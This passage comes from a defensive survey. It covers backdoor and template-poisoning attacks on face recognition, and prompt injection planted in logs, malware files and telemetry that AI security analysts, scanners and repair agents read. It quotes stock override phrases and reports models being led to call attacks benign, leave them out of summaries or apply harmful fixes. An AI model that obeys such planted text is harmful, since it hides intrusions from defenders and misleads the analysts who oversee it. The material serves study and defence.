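Real glasses worked less well. Chen and colleagues photographed five friends from five angles, in sunglasses and in reading glasses, and poisoned the training data with both real and edited pictures. With the sunglasses, 40 poisoned images were enough for the attack to succeed in every photograph of two people, but even 200 were not enough for the other three. With the reading glasses, 80 poisoned images were enough to get at least one of each person's five photographs accepted. Five photographs per person is a very small test, but an intruder may need to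 be accepted only once.

These networks could only choose among people they had seen in training. Most modern systems have to recognise people who enrol later, so they compare embeddings. Voth, Dane and colleagues (2025), in *Effective Backdoor Learning on Open-Set Face Recognition Systems*, found that the older attacks perform poorly on such systems. They instead planted backdoors by changing the network's training objective, which requires the attacker to control the training process as well as the data.

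Le Roux and colleagues then showed that poisoned data can be enough for an attack. In their scenario, an insider enrols while wearing the trigger, and anyone who wears it later matches the insider's template. This worked up to 100% of the time when they tested the embedding network alone. Without an insider, a trigger meant to match ordinary users succeeded at most 15.2% of the time.

A trigger also has to get through the rest of the pipeline. The researchers multiplied the chances at each step to get what they call the survival rate:

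$$\text{SR} = P(\text{face detected}) \times P(\text{judged live}) \times P(\text{falsely matched})$$

An attack succeeds only about 19% of the time if the software detects 98% of the faces, the liveness check passes 20% of those, and the last step matches 98% of the faces that pass. Small patches aimed at the embedding network had roughly this result because the liveness check rejected most of them. A faint wave pattern spread over the whole face had a survival rate of up to 71.3% in one combination of networks. Poisoning the liveness check in the same system raised the maximum to 82.5%. With a glasses trigger, the maximum was 52.5%.

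The face detector was the best target, with an attack success rate of up to 93.4%. The backdoor made it misplace the eyes and mouth, so the software straightened the face wrongly. The later networks had never seen faces tilted like that, which may be why they accepted them as live and matched them with each other. A company that inspects only the network that identifies people could therefore miss the backdoor.

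Software added all these triggers to existing photographs, and a person cannot wear a faint wave pattern. In the main experiments, the attacks also needed at least 5% of the training images to be poisoned, far more than Chen and colleagues used. Researchers disagree about whether criminals could manage this. *Rethinking the Vulnerabilities of Face Recognition Systems* calls training-data attacks "far from feasible", because outsiders rarely know which system they face. Le Roux and colleagues reply in effect that many companies buy their data and networks from others, any of whom could be malicious. Both points seem fair, though the fraudsters in Shanghai and New Jersey did not need a backdoor.

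An attacker may not need to poison anything. In the 2024 paper's own attack, an insider enrols wearing a mask designed to give similar embeddings to everyone who wears it, even on a clean network. Le Roux and colleagues found that this attack survived the pipeline about as well as their patch backdoors, though the mask is larger and easier to notice. A guard or clerk who watches people enrol could stop it.

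Finding a planted trigger is harder. *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks* (Raj, Pal and Arora, 2025) tested a method that looks for natural triggers such as green sunglasses or a red hat. The correct trigger was among the method's top five guesses 74% of the time, compared with 56% for a simple brute-force search.

### Templates that update themselves

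People's appearance changes as they age, grow beards or start wearing glasses, so some face recognition systems add newly accepted images to a user's template. An attacker can use these updates to change the template without altering the training data.

Suppose a face recognition system stores an employee's template as the average of ten images, all at position 0 on a line. It accepts any image within a distance of 1 of the template and adds each accepted image to the average. A dishonest contractor's face is at 1.3, so the system rejects it. The contractor wears something that shifts the face's embedding to 1, and the system accepts the image, which moves the average to 0.09. The contractor then submits images at 1.09, 1.17 and 1.25, and the system accepts each in turn, moving the average to 0.32. The contractor's bare face is now 0.98 away, so the system accepts it. The employee is 0.32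 away and still gets in, so nothing seems wrong.

Lovisotto and colleagues simulated this with 1,000 pairs of attackers and victims. Each attacker had one photograph of the victim, and software added patterned glasses to the attacker's own pictures. The liveness check is less of an obstacle to this attack because the attacker presents a living face. An attack counted as successful once the system accepted more than half of the pictures of the attacker without the glasses. When the template was a simple average, 1 to 4% of attacks succeeded after one attempt to add an image, 9 to 20% after three and 77 to 97% after ten, depending on the network. When the system compared each face with the most similar stored image, 93 to 98% succeeded after three attempts, because a single planted image can be enough to match. The victims' false rejection rate hardly changed.

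Those results depend on the attacker knowing which network the system uses. When the attacker had to design the glasses using a different network, the success rate after ten attempts fell to between 5% and 30%. A real attacker would also need repeated access to the victim's phone or door, and real glasses would look slightly different to the camera each time.

One defence checks the direction of changes to the template, because poisoned images all move it towards the attacker while ordinary variation is more scattered. A detector based on this caught over 99% of attacks after two planted images. Its equal error rate was 7 to 14%, partly because a new pair of glasses also changes every picture in the same direction. A false alarm does little harm if the system only skips an update. A system can also ask for a PIN before it changes the template, as Windows Hello did when Lovisotto and colleagues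 wrote, though this is less convenient.

### Testing the liveness check

ISO/IEC 30107-3 is the long-established international standard for testing defences against presentation attacks. Testers report the share of attacks that a defence passes as live and the share of real people it classes as attacks. NIST uses the same two rates in its tests. Lowering one rate tends to raise the other, as with false acceptance and false rejection, so a vendor who quotes only one gives buyers little basis for judging the defence.

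The US Department of Homeland Security had 18 liveness systems tested at a facility in Maryland. Twelve were passive, meaning they only analyse the image, and six were active, meaning the user has to do something. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* reports that only one passive system and three active ones met the minimum standard for catching attacks. The table shows three of the best.

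| System | Attacks passed as live | Real people rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Paravision (passive) | 1.7% | under 0.5% |
| Idemia Public Security (active) | 3.3% | 4.8% |
| Unnamed active system | 0% | about 6% |

Paravision's system took 2.3 seconds and Idemia's took 23, so asking the user to do something isn't obviously worth the extra time. As in tests of prompt injection, a 0% result covers only the attacks the testers tried.

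The figures also don't apply to camera injection, because an injected video never passes in front of the camera. The European standards body CEN covers such attacks in a separate specification, CEN/TS 18099, published in November 2024 as *Biometric data injection attack detection*. It sets out shared definitions and a shared method for evaluating detectors. It doesn't cover how to evaluate cryptographic hardware, although a signature from a trusted camera is one of the more promising ways to prove that a video is real. CEN approved the specification provisionally for an initial three years, with a review after two years to consider making it a full European standard. An ISO/IEC committee has also put a proposal for an international version to a ballot.

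## When a security analyst's model reads the attacker's logs

Many security teams now use a language model to read records of failed logins and rejected identity checks. The intruder writes part of each record and can use that part to send text to the model meant to detect the break-in.

### From events to alerts

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team and systems that watch an organisation's networks for attacks and respond to them. Suppose the crooked contractor tries to break into the company's website and steal the rival bids. Each request to the web server is an event, which the server records as a line in a log. Security information and event management (SIEM) software gathers logs from servers, laptops and cloud services and checks them against rules, such as one that matches fifty failed logins within a minute. When a rule matches, the SIEM raises an alert. An analyst then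 triages the alert, either closing it as harmless or passing it on for investigation.

Fuchs (2026), in *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs*, reports that security teams receive more than 3,000 alerts a day and that many organisations never investigate nearly half of them. A language model is too slow and expensive to read every log line, so it usually reads only what simpler software has flagged. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, simulated a large company's systems, which produced about 420,000 events a day. Ordinary detectors reduced these to 4,732 warning signals and then to 85 alerts, and the model read only the alerts.

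The model may label an alert as malicious or benign, summarise what happened, or recommend a response. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) describes a triage system in which a verdict of "false positive" closes the alert, possibly without any human review, so a wrong label can be final. Help Net Security's *The best defense against AI attacks* (2026) covers a survey of 536 IT and security professionals in which 78% were actively using AI, but 63% reported significant shortcomings in how it detects or responds to threats.

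### The fields an outsider fills in

| Log field | What it normally contains | How an attacker can write there |
|---|---|---|
| Browser identification (the "user agent") | The visitor's browser and version | Send other text in its place |
| Requested address | The page the visitor wants | Ask for a page that doesn't exist |
| Submitted data | The contents of a web form | Fill in the form |
| Attempted username | The account someone tried to use | Type a sentence as the name and fail to log in |
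| Domain lookup | The site a computer is looking for | Look up an invented name |
| Cloud file name | The file someone opened or uploaded | Upload or request a file with a chosen name |

The server fills in other fields itself, such as the time and whether the login succeeded. An attacker can influence these only by behaving differently.

Hostile text can also reach the model from outside the company's logs. Many SIEMs look up suspicious network addresses in shared lists of known threats. *Architecting the Secure AI-SOC* (Gazani, Kounoupidis and colleagues, 2026) points out that an attacker could report an address to a public list and put an injection in its description. The injection would have no effect until some company's SIEM looked up the address and added the description to an alert.

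### How logs differ from web pages and email

An injection on a web page does nothing until an agent visits the page, and the EchoLeak attack needed a long email to make sure Copilot would retrieve it. Getting an injection into a log takes no extra effort, because logging software is designed to record attacks. The attacker doesn't need an account, since even a failed login puts the text in the log.

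The attack and the injection can also arrive in the same request. The contractor might try to break into the database through the requested URL and add a note that this is an approved security test. A blatant attack is more likely to trigger a detection rule, and the model would then read the note in the resulting alert.

A company can't delete suspicious text from its logs as freely as it deletes suspicious emails, because its analysts need that text as evidence. Hostile content also doesn't stand out as unusual in logs, since they are partly meant to record hostile activity.

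A successful attack can also go unnoticed. A stolen file or a misdirected payment may eventually attract attention, but if the model closes the contractor's alert, the SOC sees what it would see on a quiet day. Nobody would then report an incident, so public databases probably omit most successful attacks of this kind. An attacker may instead prefer to distract or obstruct the SOC. *Poisoning the SOC*, a 2026 conference poster by Seymour, lists decoy investigations and blocked analysis among the possible effects, along with suppressed alerts.

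### Poisoning the Watchtower

*Poisoning the Watchtower* (Pandey and Bhujang, 2026) is the most detailed test of these attacks on an analyst's model. It covers all 48 combinations of four attack types, four levels of defence and three tasks. Each combination used 200 artificial log entries, 120 of which recorded attacks such as password guessing or SQL injection. The researchers added a prompt injection to one attacker-written field in each malicious entry. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, then labelled the entry, summarised it or recommended a response.

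The first attack type was a plain override, and the second falsely claimed authority, for example by posing as a SOC administrator who had approved the entry. The third forged the structure of the prompt by imitating the end of the log and adding a verdict of "benign" below it. The last was an override that looked like encoded text, although none of it was encoded.

With no defence, the software pasted the log fields straight into the prompt. The first defence put tags around each field and warned the model that the contents were untrusted. The second added a filter that replaced suspicious phrases. The third used the tags without the filter, but limited the model to fixed labels or prewritten sentences. An attack succeeded if the model labelled the malicious entry benign, left out or played down the attack in a summary, or advised against taking action.

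| Task and attack | No defence | Tags | Tags and filter | Tags and fixed answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label, false authority | 68% | 15% | 22% | 33% |
| Label, forged structure | 17% | 17% | 22% | 16% |
| Summary, false authority | 49% | 44% | 35% | 24% |
| Summary, forged structure | 96% | 75% | 27% | 38% |
| Advice, false authority | 34% | 11% | 21% | 20% |
| Advice, forged structure | 39% | 37% | 8% | 10% |

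Plain overrides succeeded 0% of the time on labels and at most 15% on the other tasks. The text that looked encoded never worked.

Fixed answers reduced the average success rate across all attacks and tasks from 26.6% with no defence to 11.8%. But half of those results are from the two weak attack types, which a sensible attacker wouldn't use. For false authority and forged structure alone, the average fell from about 50% to just under 25%, and the filter worked as well as fixed answers.

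Making the model choose from a fixed set of labels even made one attack more effective. False authority got 15% of malicious entries labelled benign when the model had tags alone, but 33% when it had both tags and fixed labels. Pandey and Bhujang suggest that with so few options, the model's deference to the supposed administrator led it to choose "benign" more often.

Summaries were the easiest to corrupt, probably because the model chooses what to mention and can mislead by omission. With no defence, forged structure corrupted 96% of summaries, but the researchers counted an explicit "benign" label in none of them, so a monitor that counted only such labels would have missed all of these attacks. Searching for the word "benign" might have caught a few, since the paper quotes one summary that described a clear SQL injection as routine traffic that "has been classified as benign".

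These figures come from artificial logs and one small model. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) found that GPT-4o-mini sorted 75% of 100 alerts correctly, compared with 96% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 98% for GPT-5. GPT-4o-mini mostly erred by treating harmless alerts as real attacks, so poor judgement alone probably doesn't explain the attacks it missed in the Watchtower tests. The test with fake encoded text supports this, because that text had no effect on the model and it missed no attacks.

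Older results can be a poor guide to newer models. Pandey and Bhujang built a simulated analyst based on earlier prompt injection research. It predicted that plain overrides would get 92% of undefended entries labelled benign, but the real figure was zero.

### Tests on newer models

Canale tested two newer Google models, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Gemini 4, on simulated alerts. Fixed instructions hardly worked. When they appeared in every field the attacker could write to, Flash-Lite closed the alert for one additional attack because of them, and Gemini 4 closed none.

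Plausible cover stories worked better. In this test, a second model played the attacker, wrote text for those fields, saw only the verdict and tried again. One successful text presented an intrusion as a debugging session that the engineering team had approved. Flash-Lite closed 19 of 46 attacks without any added text. Cover stories got it to close 22% of the others on the first try and 56% within eight tries. Gemini 4 closed 4 of 28 attacks without added text. With cover stories, it closed 17% of the rest on the first try and no more in the next three tries.

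A real attacker wouldn't normally see the verdict, so the later tries overstate the risk somewhat, but the first tries needed no feedback. Telling a model to treat log fields as data does little against a cover story, because a false explanation is itself data. Failed attempts can also backfire, since most of the attacker's texts led the models to call the activity malicious.

Both models also missed many attacks even when the attacker did nothing to manipulate them. In one simulated run, Gemini 4 closed every alert for 12 of the 39 attacks that the detectors had found. It also cut false alarms from 32.7 a day to 3.3, so a SOC could easily regard it as a success.

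Other researchers report very different success rates for injection. Karanjai, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Context Contamination in LLM Analysis of Network Security Logs*, tested three production models on 12,847 log entries, about a fifth of them hostile. Attacks succeeded 83.4% of the time on average. Splitting an injection across several entries, which gets it past filters that check one entry at a time, worked 76.4% of the time. Combining input filters, better prompts and output checks reduced the success rate to 8.4%. Emerging Evaluations Project's *The blind sentinel* reported a rate of 16.1% in 2,250 runs on five open models that summarised network logs.

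These tests used different tasks, attacks and definitions of success, so the gap between their results is weak evidence of whether models are improving. But the choice of model matters. Shah (2026), in *LogJack*, gave eight models the same poisoned cloud logs and tools for running commands. Llama 3.3 70B issued the attacker's exact command in 86.2% of trials, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 never did.

### Real log formats and a real product

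In 2025, a researcher at SpiderLabs, part of the security company LevelBlue, tried the attack on three common types of log. In each test, described in LevelBlue's *Rogue AI Agents In Your SOCs and SIEMs*, the researcher gave a different model the role of SOC assistant and asked it for a summary.

In the first test, the browser identification field in a web server log contained an instruction to report a false source address and not mention the change. The model did both. The instruction also worked when it was placed in the requested URL. In the second test, the username in a failed login over SSH, a common way to log in to servers remotely, contained an instruction, and the summary again gave the false address.

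The third test used Windows login records. Windows recorded all 120 characters entered as a username and another 120 entered as a domain. This left more room for an injection than the researcher had expected, because the documentation limited usernames to 20 characters. The resulting summary attributed a failed login to an unrelated payroll computer. An attacker could use this to keep analysts busy with the wrong machine. Microsoft decided that the long fields didn't need an immediate fix.

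LevelBlue published one response per injection and didn't name the models, so the tests show that the attack can work but not how often. A SOC could prevent this particular deception by having ordinary software copy addresses and computer names from the log into the summary, so the model never has to restate them.

Tenable, another security company, attacked a product that customers were already using. Google's Gemini Cloud Assist helps companies manage their cloud services and can explain their logs. Tenable's *Google Cloud Platform (GCP) Gemini Cloud Assist Prompt Injection Vulnerability* describes how an attacker could hide an instruction in the part of a web request that identifies the browser. When a user asked Gemini about the logs, its answer included a link to a phishing page. Even a general question about the latest activity could lead Gemini to the poisoned entry. The user would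 see the injected text only after clicking "Additional prompt details".

According to SecurityWeek's *Google Patches Gemini AI Hacks Involving Poisoned Logs, Search Results*, several Google Cloud services would log such a request from someone who hadn't signed in, so an attacker could send the same text to many companies at once. Tenable's researchers also thought an attacker could have Gemini look up sensitive details of a customer's systems and put them in a link, but they did not claim to have done this.

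Tenable reported the flaw in December 2024, and Google said in March 2025 that it had fixed the problem. Gemini's log summaries now show links as plain text that users can't click. Like many fixes for prompt injection, this blocks only one harmful result, and it wouldn't stop Gemini from leaving an attack out of a summary.

### Decoys that collect attacker text

Some companies set up decoys, such as a fake storage folder with a tempting name. No employee has a reason to open it, so any visit is suspicious. In *Agentic Cloud Decoys*, Manivannan and Alharthi (2026) connected a decoy folder to an agent that investigates each visit and writes a report for analysts.

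They warn that a decoy makes injection easier because it exists to attract intruders. If it accepts uploads, an intruder can fill it with file names that contain instructions for the defender's model. The model might then repeat the intruder's version of events or use its tools on something outside the investigation. Analysts may be inclined to believe the resulting report because the model's other reports are well supported.

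Manivannan and Alharthi divide each log record into fields that the cloud provider works out itself, such as the time, network address and action, and fields that the visitor supplies, such as file names and browser identification. Their system uses only the provider's fields to decide which events belong to the same visit, so intruders can't disguise one visit as several by changing the text they supply. They also recommend shortening the visitor's text, neutralising special characters and marking the text as data before the model reads it, but their prototype does none of this. The prototype completely reconstructed nine of ten test intrusions, none of which included a prompt injection.

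### When the AI says "safe"

An analyst who checks the model's verdicts might catch its mistakes. However, in *ИИ-расследователь в центре мониторинга. Где кончается автономия и начинается риск*, a Russian article on AI investigators in security operations centres, Antipov (2026) reported that analysts missed three times as many attacks when an AI had told them "safe". The figure very probably comes from a trial at Microsoft that Bono (2025) describes in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*.

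Bono recruited 167 professional analysts and gave each of them 25 emails that Microsoft employees had reported as suspicious. One group saw the verdicts and explanations of Microsoft's phishing triage agent, while a control group worked without them. The agent had made no mistakes on these emails, so Bono gave one malicious email in each set a false verdict of "not malicious" and a plausible explanation. Analysts who saw the false verdict missed the email 46% of the time, compared with 17% in the control group.

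The control group also wrongly flagged 35% of the harmless emails, compared with 14% for analysts who saw the agent's verdicts. Some of the control group's success with the planted errors may therefore come from flagging more emails overall.

Analysts who saw the agent's verdicts were not significantly more likely than the control group to accept false verdicts of "malicious". They mostly agreed with the agent when it cleared an email, so Bono concludes that having people check those emails has little benefit. If analysts reviewed only the emails the agent flagged as malicious, they would find up to 6.5 times as many real threats per minute.

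That is a reasonable trade when errors are accidental and rare, but it is much riskier when an attacker can cause them. Even the analysts who trusted the agent too much caught 54% of the malicious emails it had supposedly cleared, and they would have caught none without review. The trial used phishing emails and planted errors, so the rates could differ for log summaries that an attacker has manipulated.

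Analysts in a working SOC seem to have been more sceptical. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) reports seven cases in which an AI assistant and an analyst disagreed. In all seven, the assistant had called the activity malicious and the analyst closed the case as benign. Analysts also noticed when the assistant cited a web address that wasn't in the evidence. The seven cases don't contradict Bono's result, because overruling a false alarm is different from questioning an all-clear.

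### Defences that keep the evidence

A SOC can filter injections out of what the model reads while keeping the original record for analysts. Gazani and colleagues set up a SIEM to shorten overlong fields, replace known injection phrases with a marker and raise a separate alert. The alert is useful because there is no reason for a genuine browser to send instructions to an AI, so an injection attempt is itself evidence of an attack.

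The software still has to recognise the injection attempt. In one test of 20 poisoned alerts, the SIEM's rules caught 3 and a second check by a language model caught 18. Commercial detectors can do much worse. In Shah's tests, Microsoft's detector caught 1 of 32 injections in cloud logs and Google's caught none, although both recognised the same text outside a log.

Pandey and Bhujang recommend keeping each field's origin visible all the way to the analyst's screen. Tags in the prompt aren't enough, since forged structure still corrupted 75% of summaries when every field was tagged. An analyst who can see that a claim of approval came from a username box has good reason to distrust it.

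They would also require the model to cite specific fields for any benign verdict. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* gives similar triage instructions. The model can close an alert only if evidence explains the activity as harmless, or if the alert shows no sign of an attacker's tools, reconnaissance or unusual behaviour. It isn't supposed to treat a persuasive argument as evidence.

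Citations help only if they point to something the attacker didn't write. In Canale's tests, both Gemini models cited only events that were in the evidence, yet both wrongly closed attacks. A cover story that mentions an approved repair ticket gives the model a real field to cite, so software should check that the ticket exists in the company's own records. Strict citation rules could also leave correct findings without enough support. In *APTInvestBench*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) found that eleven models gathered enough evidence for 44.3% of the attack steps they could have established, but cited enough for only 25.0%.

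The firmest limit is to stop the model from closing serious alerts. In Canale's recommended system, ordinary software gives each user, device or service a risk score $r$ between 0 and 1. When a detector raises a signal with weight $w$, the score becomes

$$r_{\text{new}} = 1 - (1 - r)(1 - w)$$

Two signals, each with a weight of 0.7, raise the score from 0 to 0.7 and then to 0.91. The score fades over several hours, but a new signal can never lower it, however innocent the accompanying text sounds. Any alert with a score of 0.9 or more goes straight to an analyst. The model may close an alert with a lower score only if it reports at least 90% confidence that the activity is benign.

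Across three simulations, the detectors found 127 attacks. Of these, 102 reached analysts regardless of the model's verdict, some because rare, severe signals bypassed the model. Gemini 4 decided whether analysts saw the other 25 and missed none, while false alarms fell from 17.8 a day to 5.8. In three new simulations, it missed 4 of the 23 attacks left to its verdict. Canale also tested cover stories against the whole system on seven attacks. The stories hid none of the attacks, because each had raised another alert that analysts still saw.

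The confidence requirement is the weaker part of this policy. Small models that Canale trained for the job output a confidence of 90% with every answer, so the requirement never stopped them from closing an alert. The risk score depends on detectors that recognise the attack. The detectors found 113 of 128 attacks (88%) of the kinds Canale used to tune their rules, but only 14 of 81 (17%) of the kinds held back from tuning. An intruder who uses an unfamiliar method may never trigger an alert, and one who sets off only a few weak signals may keep the score below 0.9, where the model can still close the alert.

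## Attacks on malware scanners, self-updating detectors and repair agents

Some other defensive systems give an attacker more opportunities than log-reading models do, because log fields are short and the models that read them often only advise an analyst. Malware scanners read whole files that the attacker wrote, some detectors learn from the traffic they watch, and repair agents can change the systems they examine.

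### Messages to the scanner

A scanner built on a language model decides whether a file is malicious. *The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away* (Cohen, 2026) describes the usual setup, in which software gives the model a system prompt about analysing malware and adds the file's contents. Models are good at working out what deliberately obscured code does, which fixed rules do badly. But an attacker can also put ordinary sentences in a comment or an unused piece of text in the file without changing how the program runs. *Ignore all instructions and read this blog* (Fetterman, 2026) calls attempts to defeat automated AI analysis "AI-analysis evasion".

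In June 2025, someone in the Netherlands uploaded a half-finished malicious program to VirusTotal, a site that checks suspicious files. Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) describes an instruction inside it to forget all earlier instructions and report that the file contained no malware. The instruction failed against OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1, which both continued their analysis. According to Check Point's *AI Evasion*, Check Point's own system also flagged the file as malicious and noted the injection. Check Point believes this was the first documented case of such an attempt, though the program may only have been an experiment.

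Other attackers have put such text in code packages, which developers download from public libraries and build into their own software. The Hacker News (2025) reported on a malicious JavaScript package, uploaded in February 2024, that had 18,988 downloads by December 2025. It contained a short assurance that the code was legitimate and tested. Koi Security, which analysed the package, doesn't know whether this fooled any tool, and the download count isn't evidence that it did.

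The messages became more elaborate in 2026. SC Media reported that Hades, a variant of the Shai-Hulud family of malware, arrived in Python packages and stole developers' passwords and keys. StepSecurity found text at the start of the malware's code with instructions to ignore the code below, classify the package as clean and write a favourable security report. Schneier (2026), in *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis*, quotes an analysis by the security company Socket, which found that the trick could disrupt a carelessly designed AI scanner but was not a "magical bypass" of conventional detection.

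SentinelLABS's *macOS.Gaslight* (2026) describes Mac malware that SentinelLABS links to North Korea. The malware contains 38 fake system messages about expired credentials, a full disk and repeated failures, laid out to imitate an analysis tool's own prompt. They are apparently meant to make the model analyzing the malware treat its session as broken and stop. SentinelLABS reports no test of whether this works.

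Cloudflare hosts small programs for its customers, and in March 2026 it found scripts for disguising internet traffic that contained thousands of lines of comments assuring AI reviewers that the code was safe. Cloudflare's *Threat report* (2026) describes a test in which its researchers scattered similar comments through copies of 100 malicious or abusive scripts and gave them to seven models. Twenty comments cut the detection rate of one cheaper model from 90% to 67%. The rates of the three leading models stayed the same or rose slightly. With 1,000 comments, five of the seven models caught more scripts than they had with none, presumably because so many assurances looked suspicious.

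Cloudflare concludes that the comments work best when they make up less than 1% of a file, because detection in that range averaged 53%, compared with 67% for files without comments. That comparison is misleading. A few comments make up such a small share only in a large file, and the models missed most large files anyway:

| File size | Scripts | Detected with no comments | With 1 comment | With 20 comments |
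|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 100 KB | 36 | 94.1% | 93.7% | 99.0% |
| 100–500 KB | 18 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 500 KB–1 MB | 3 | 70.8% | 65.2% | 63.6% |
| 1–3 MB | 10 | 70.0% | 69.6% | 72.5% |
| Over 3 MB | 33 | 17.6% | 13.6% | 12.3% |

The comments may have lowered detection by a few points in the largest files, but file size had a much larger effect. Some of these files were too long for a model's context window, and others had a few malicious lines among thousands of lines of a legitimate code library. An attacker who can hide code this way doesn't need misleading comments. ESET, another security company, mentions a cruder version in which a package repeated one phrase tens of thousands of times, apparently to fill the context window before the model reached the malicious code.

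Cloudflare recommends deleting comments before the model reads a file. This is easy and loses little, but it wouldn't have removed the text in the sample Check Point found, because that text was part of the program's data.

### Why a refusal isn't a pass

An attacker can also try to stop the model from giving any verdict. ESET found a script that UAC-0099, a Russia-aligned group, had used in the early stages of an attack on a target in Ukraine. One comment in the script contained a request for help building a nuclear weapon, which most commercial models would refuse. The rest of the script installed a program that the group uses to deliver more malware. ESET named the trick GuardBreaker. Markovic (2026) reported it on August 31 in *Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt in malware to trip AI safety*.

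ESET doesn't name any model or product that GuardBreaker stopped, but Cohen had tested the same idea in June on a Shai-Hulud package. The file began with text resembling classified documents about weapons. Claude's safety filter blocked the analysis in every setup Cohen tried. Gemini's filter blocked it when software called the model directly, but not in the Gemini chatbot. ChatGPT, DeepSeek and a local copy of Qwen read the whole file and reported both the planted text and the hidden code.

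Cohen watched some of the blocked models begin to describe the malware before the filter replaced the answer with a refusal. The models hadn't mistaken the file for a safe one, so a more capable model wouldn't necessarily help. A change to the filter could, and vendors adjust their filters often.

A refusal leaves the check unfinished. If the company's software installs a package unless the scanner answers "malicious", then a refusal, an empty reply or a garbled reply has the same effect as a clean result. Requiring an explicit "no malware found" stops the installation in all three cases. Garbled replies can occur, as some leading models in Cloudflare's test stopped following the required answer format when a script contained 1,000 comments.

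The stricter rule lets an attacker cause delays by provoking refusals, but the software can run checks that don't involve a language model before it sends a refusal to a person. Conventional rules could have caught the package Cohen tested, which ran a script on installation although it supposedly contained only definitions for other code to use. A request for weapons advice in the middle of a script is also good evidence that the script is malicious.

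The refusal trick has worked on some models in tests, and false assurances have worked on at least one cheaper model. None of these companies identifies a scanner in real use that passed malware because of planted text.

### Slowly changing what counts as normal

Many detectors measure activity, such as the number of requests to a website, instead of reading text. They raise an alarm when a measurement is too far from normal. Normal activity changes as a company grows, so some detectors keep updating themselves from live traffic. An attacker can poison these detectors slowly by shifting what they treat as normal a little at a time, as in the attack on face templates that update themselves.

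Suppose the crooked contractor wants to flood the company's bid portal on deadline day so that rivals can't submit their bids. The portal normally gets 100,000 requests a day, and the flood would bring the total to 200,000. The detector keeps a moving average $m$ and updates it with each day's total $x$:

$$m_{\text{new}} = 0.9\,m + 0.1\,x$$

It raises an alarm if $x$ is more than 20% above $m$. The limit starts at 120,000, so the flood would set off the alarm and the company could block it.

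The contractor instead sends just enough junk each day to bring the total up to the limit. On the first day the total is 120,000, which raises the average to 102,000 and the limit to 122,400. Each further day raises both by another 2%:

$$m_{\text{new}} = 0.9\,m + 0.1 \times 1.2\,m = 1.02\,m$$

After 26 days the limit is about 200,800, and the flood gets through without an alarm.

The detector would be much harder to shift if it never discounted old data. If it started with a year of daily totals and gave every day equal weight, the same attack would take nearly 12 years. But the detector would also take years to adjust to legitimate growth, and the company would have to deal with false alarms in the meantime. A better compromise might be to keep an old copy of the average and have someone investigate when the new one drifts too far from it.

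The contractor's attack works partly because every day's total includes the contractor's traffic. Some detectors instead judge each request separately, by its distance from the average of earlier requests, so honest visitors keep pulling the average back. Suppose the attacker sends a share $\nu$ of all requests, each as far from the average as the detector allows, a distance $r$. The two pulls balance once the average has moved a distance $d$ from its proper place, where

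$$\nu r = (1 - \nu)\,d, \qquad \text{so} \qquad d = \frac{\nu}{1 - \nu}\,r$$

An attacker who sends 10% of the requests can't move the average by more than about 11% of $r$, however long the attack lasts. An attacker who sends half of them can move it by as much as $r$. Kloft and Laskov derived limits of this kind in *Online Anomaly Detection under Adversarial Impact* (2010) and confirmed them on real web traffic and attacks.

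The classic experiments on network traffic are in *ANTIDOTE* (2009), by Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, some of whom had also worked on the SpamBayes attack. Their detector measured traffic on every link of a large network and used a method called principal component analysis to find the few patterns that explained most of its variation. It raised an alarm when too much of the current traffic didn't fit those patterns:

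$$\lVert x - PP^{\top}x \rVert^2 > \delta$$

Here $x$ lists the traffic on each link, $P$ holds the main patterns and $\delta$ is the threshold. The simulated attacker planned to flood one route through the network and added junk traffic to that route while the detector was learning. The detector then treated large swings in the route's traffic as one of the normal patterns.

The researchers tried three versions of the attack, which differed in how much the attacker knew about the network's traffic. In all three, a moderate amount of junk made the later flood substantially more likely to escape detection. They also tested a "boiling frog" attack, in which the attacker added more junk in each training period. This took longer but needed much less junk. Replacing the detector's calculations with ones less sensitive to extreme values made it considerably harder to poison. These were simulations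 on recorded traffic, so they don't measure how often criminals attempt such attacks.

### How AIOpsDoom misleads a repair agent

When a website breaks, a repair agent can look for the cause and suggest or carry out a fix. It reads telemetry, which includes logs, performance measurements and traces of requests passing between programs. The industry calls this kind of automation AIOps, short for AI for IT operations.

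Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues, in *When AIOps Become “AI Oops”*, a paper for the 2026 USENIX Security conference, showed that an outsider could mislead such agents without any access to the company's systems. Earlier attacks on automated network defence had mostly assumed that the intruder was already inside. Their program, AIOpsDoom, works in stages:

1. It explores the public website, lists the places that accept input and identifies the server software. From this, the attacker prepares a false explanation for an error and a harmful fix to go with it.
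2. It provokes errors. For example, it asks for a page that doesn't exist or tries to follow a user who doesn't exist, with the attacker's text in place of the name. Well-designed software logs failed requests in detail, so the text ends up in the telemetry. On a simulated social network, 120 requests produced 29 records containing the text.
3. It causes enough errors to trigger the alert that starts the agent. The threshold in the main tests was 100 errors in a minute.
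4. The agent investigates the errors, finds the false explanation in the logs and accepts it as the cause.
5. The agent recommends or applies the harmful fix. This might be downgrading a database to a version with a known security flaw, which the attacker can then exploit.

In one run, the attacker planted text that attributed missing pages to the web server's handling of encryption and recommended an update from a source the attacker had chosen. The agent adopted both the diagnosis and the fix. It also looked up the exact version of the server software, which the planted text hadn't mentioned, and added it to its report. Such details make the report more convincing to a person who has to approve the fix, because they seem like something an outsider couldn't have known.

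Pasquini and colleagues tested 36 combinations of three applications, two agent designs, two models and three harmful fixes, with five runs of each. The attack succeeded in 90% of the 180 runs. Downgrades succeeded slightly more often than the other fixes, at 93%, probably because they resemble ordinary repairs. The success rate was 96% with GPT-4o and 84% with GPT-4.1. The most resistant combination of agent and model still accepted the harmful fix in 82.2% of runs.

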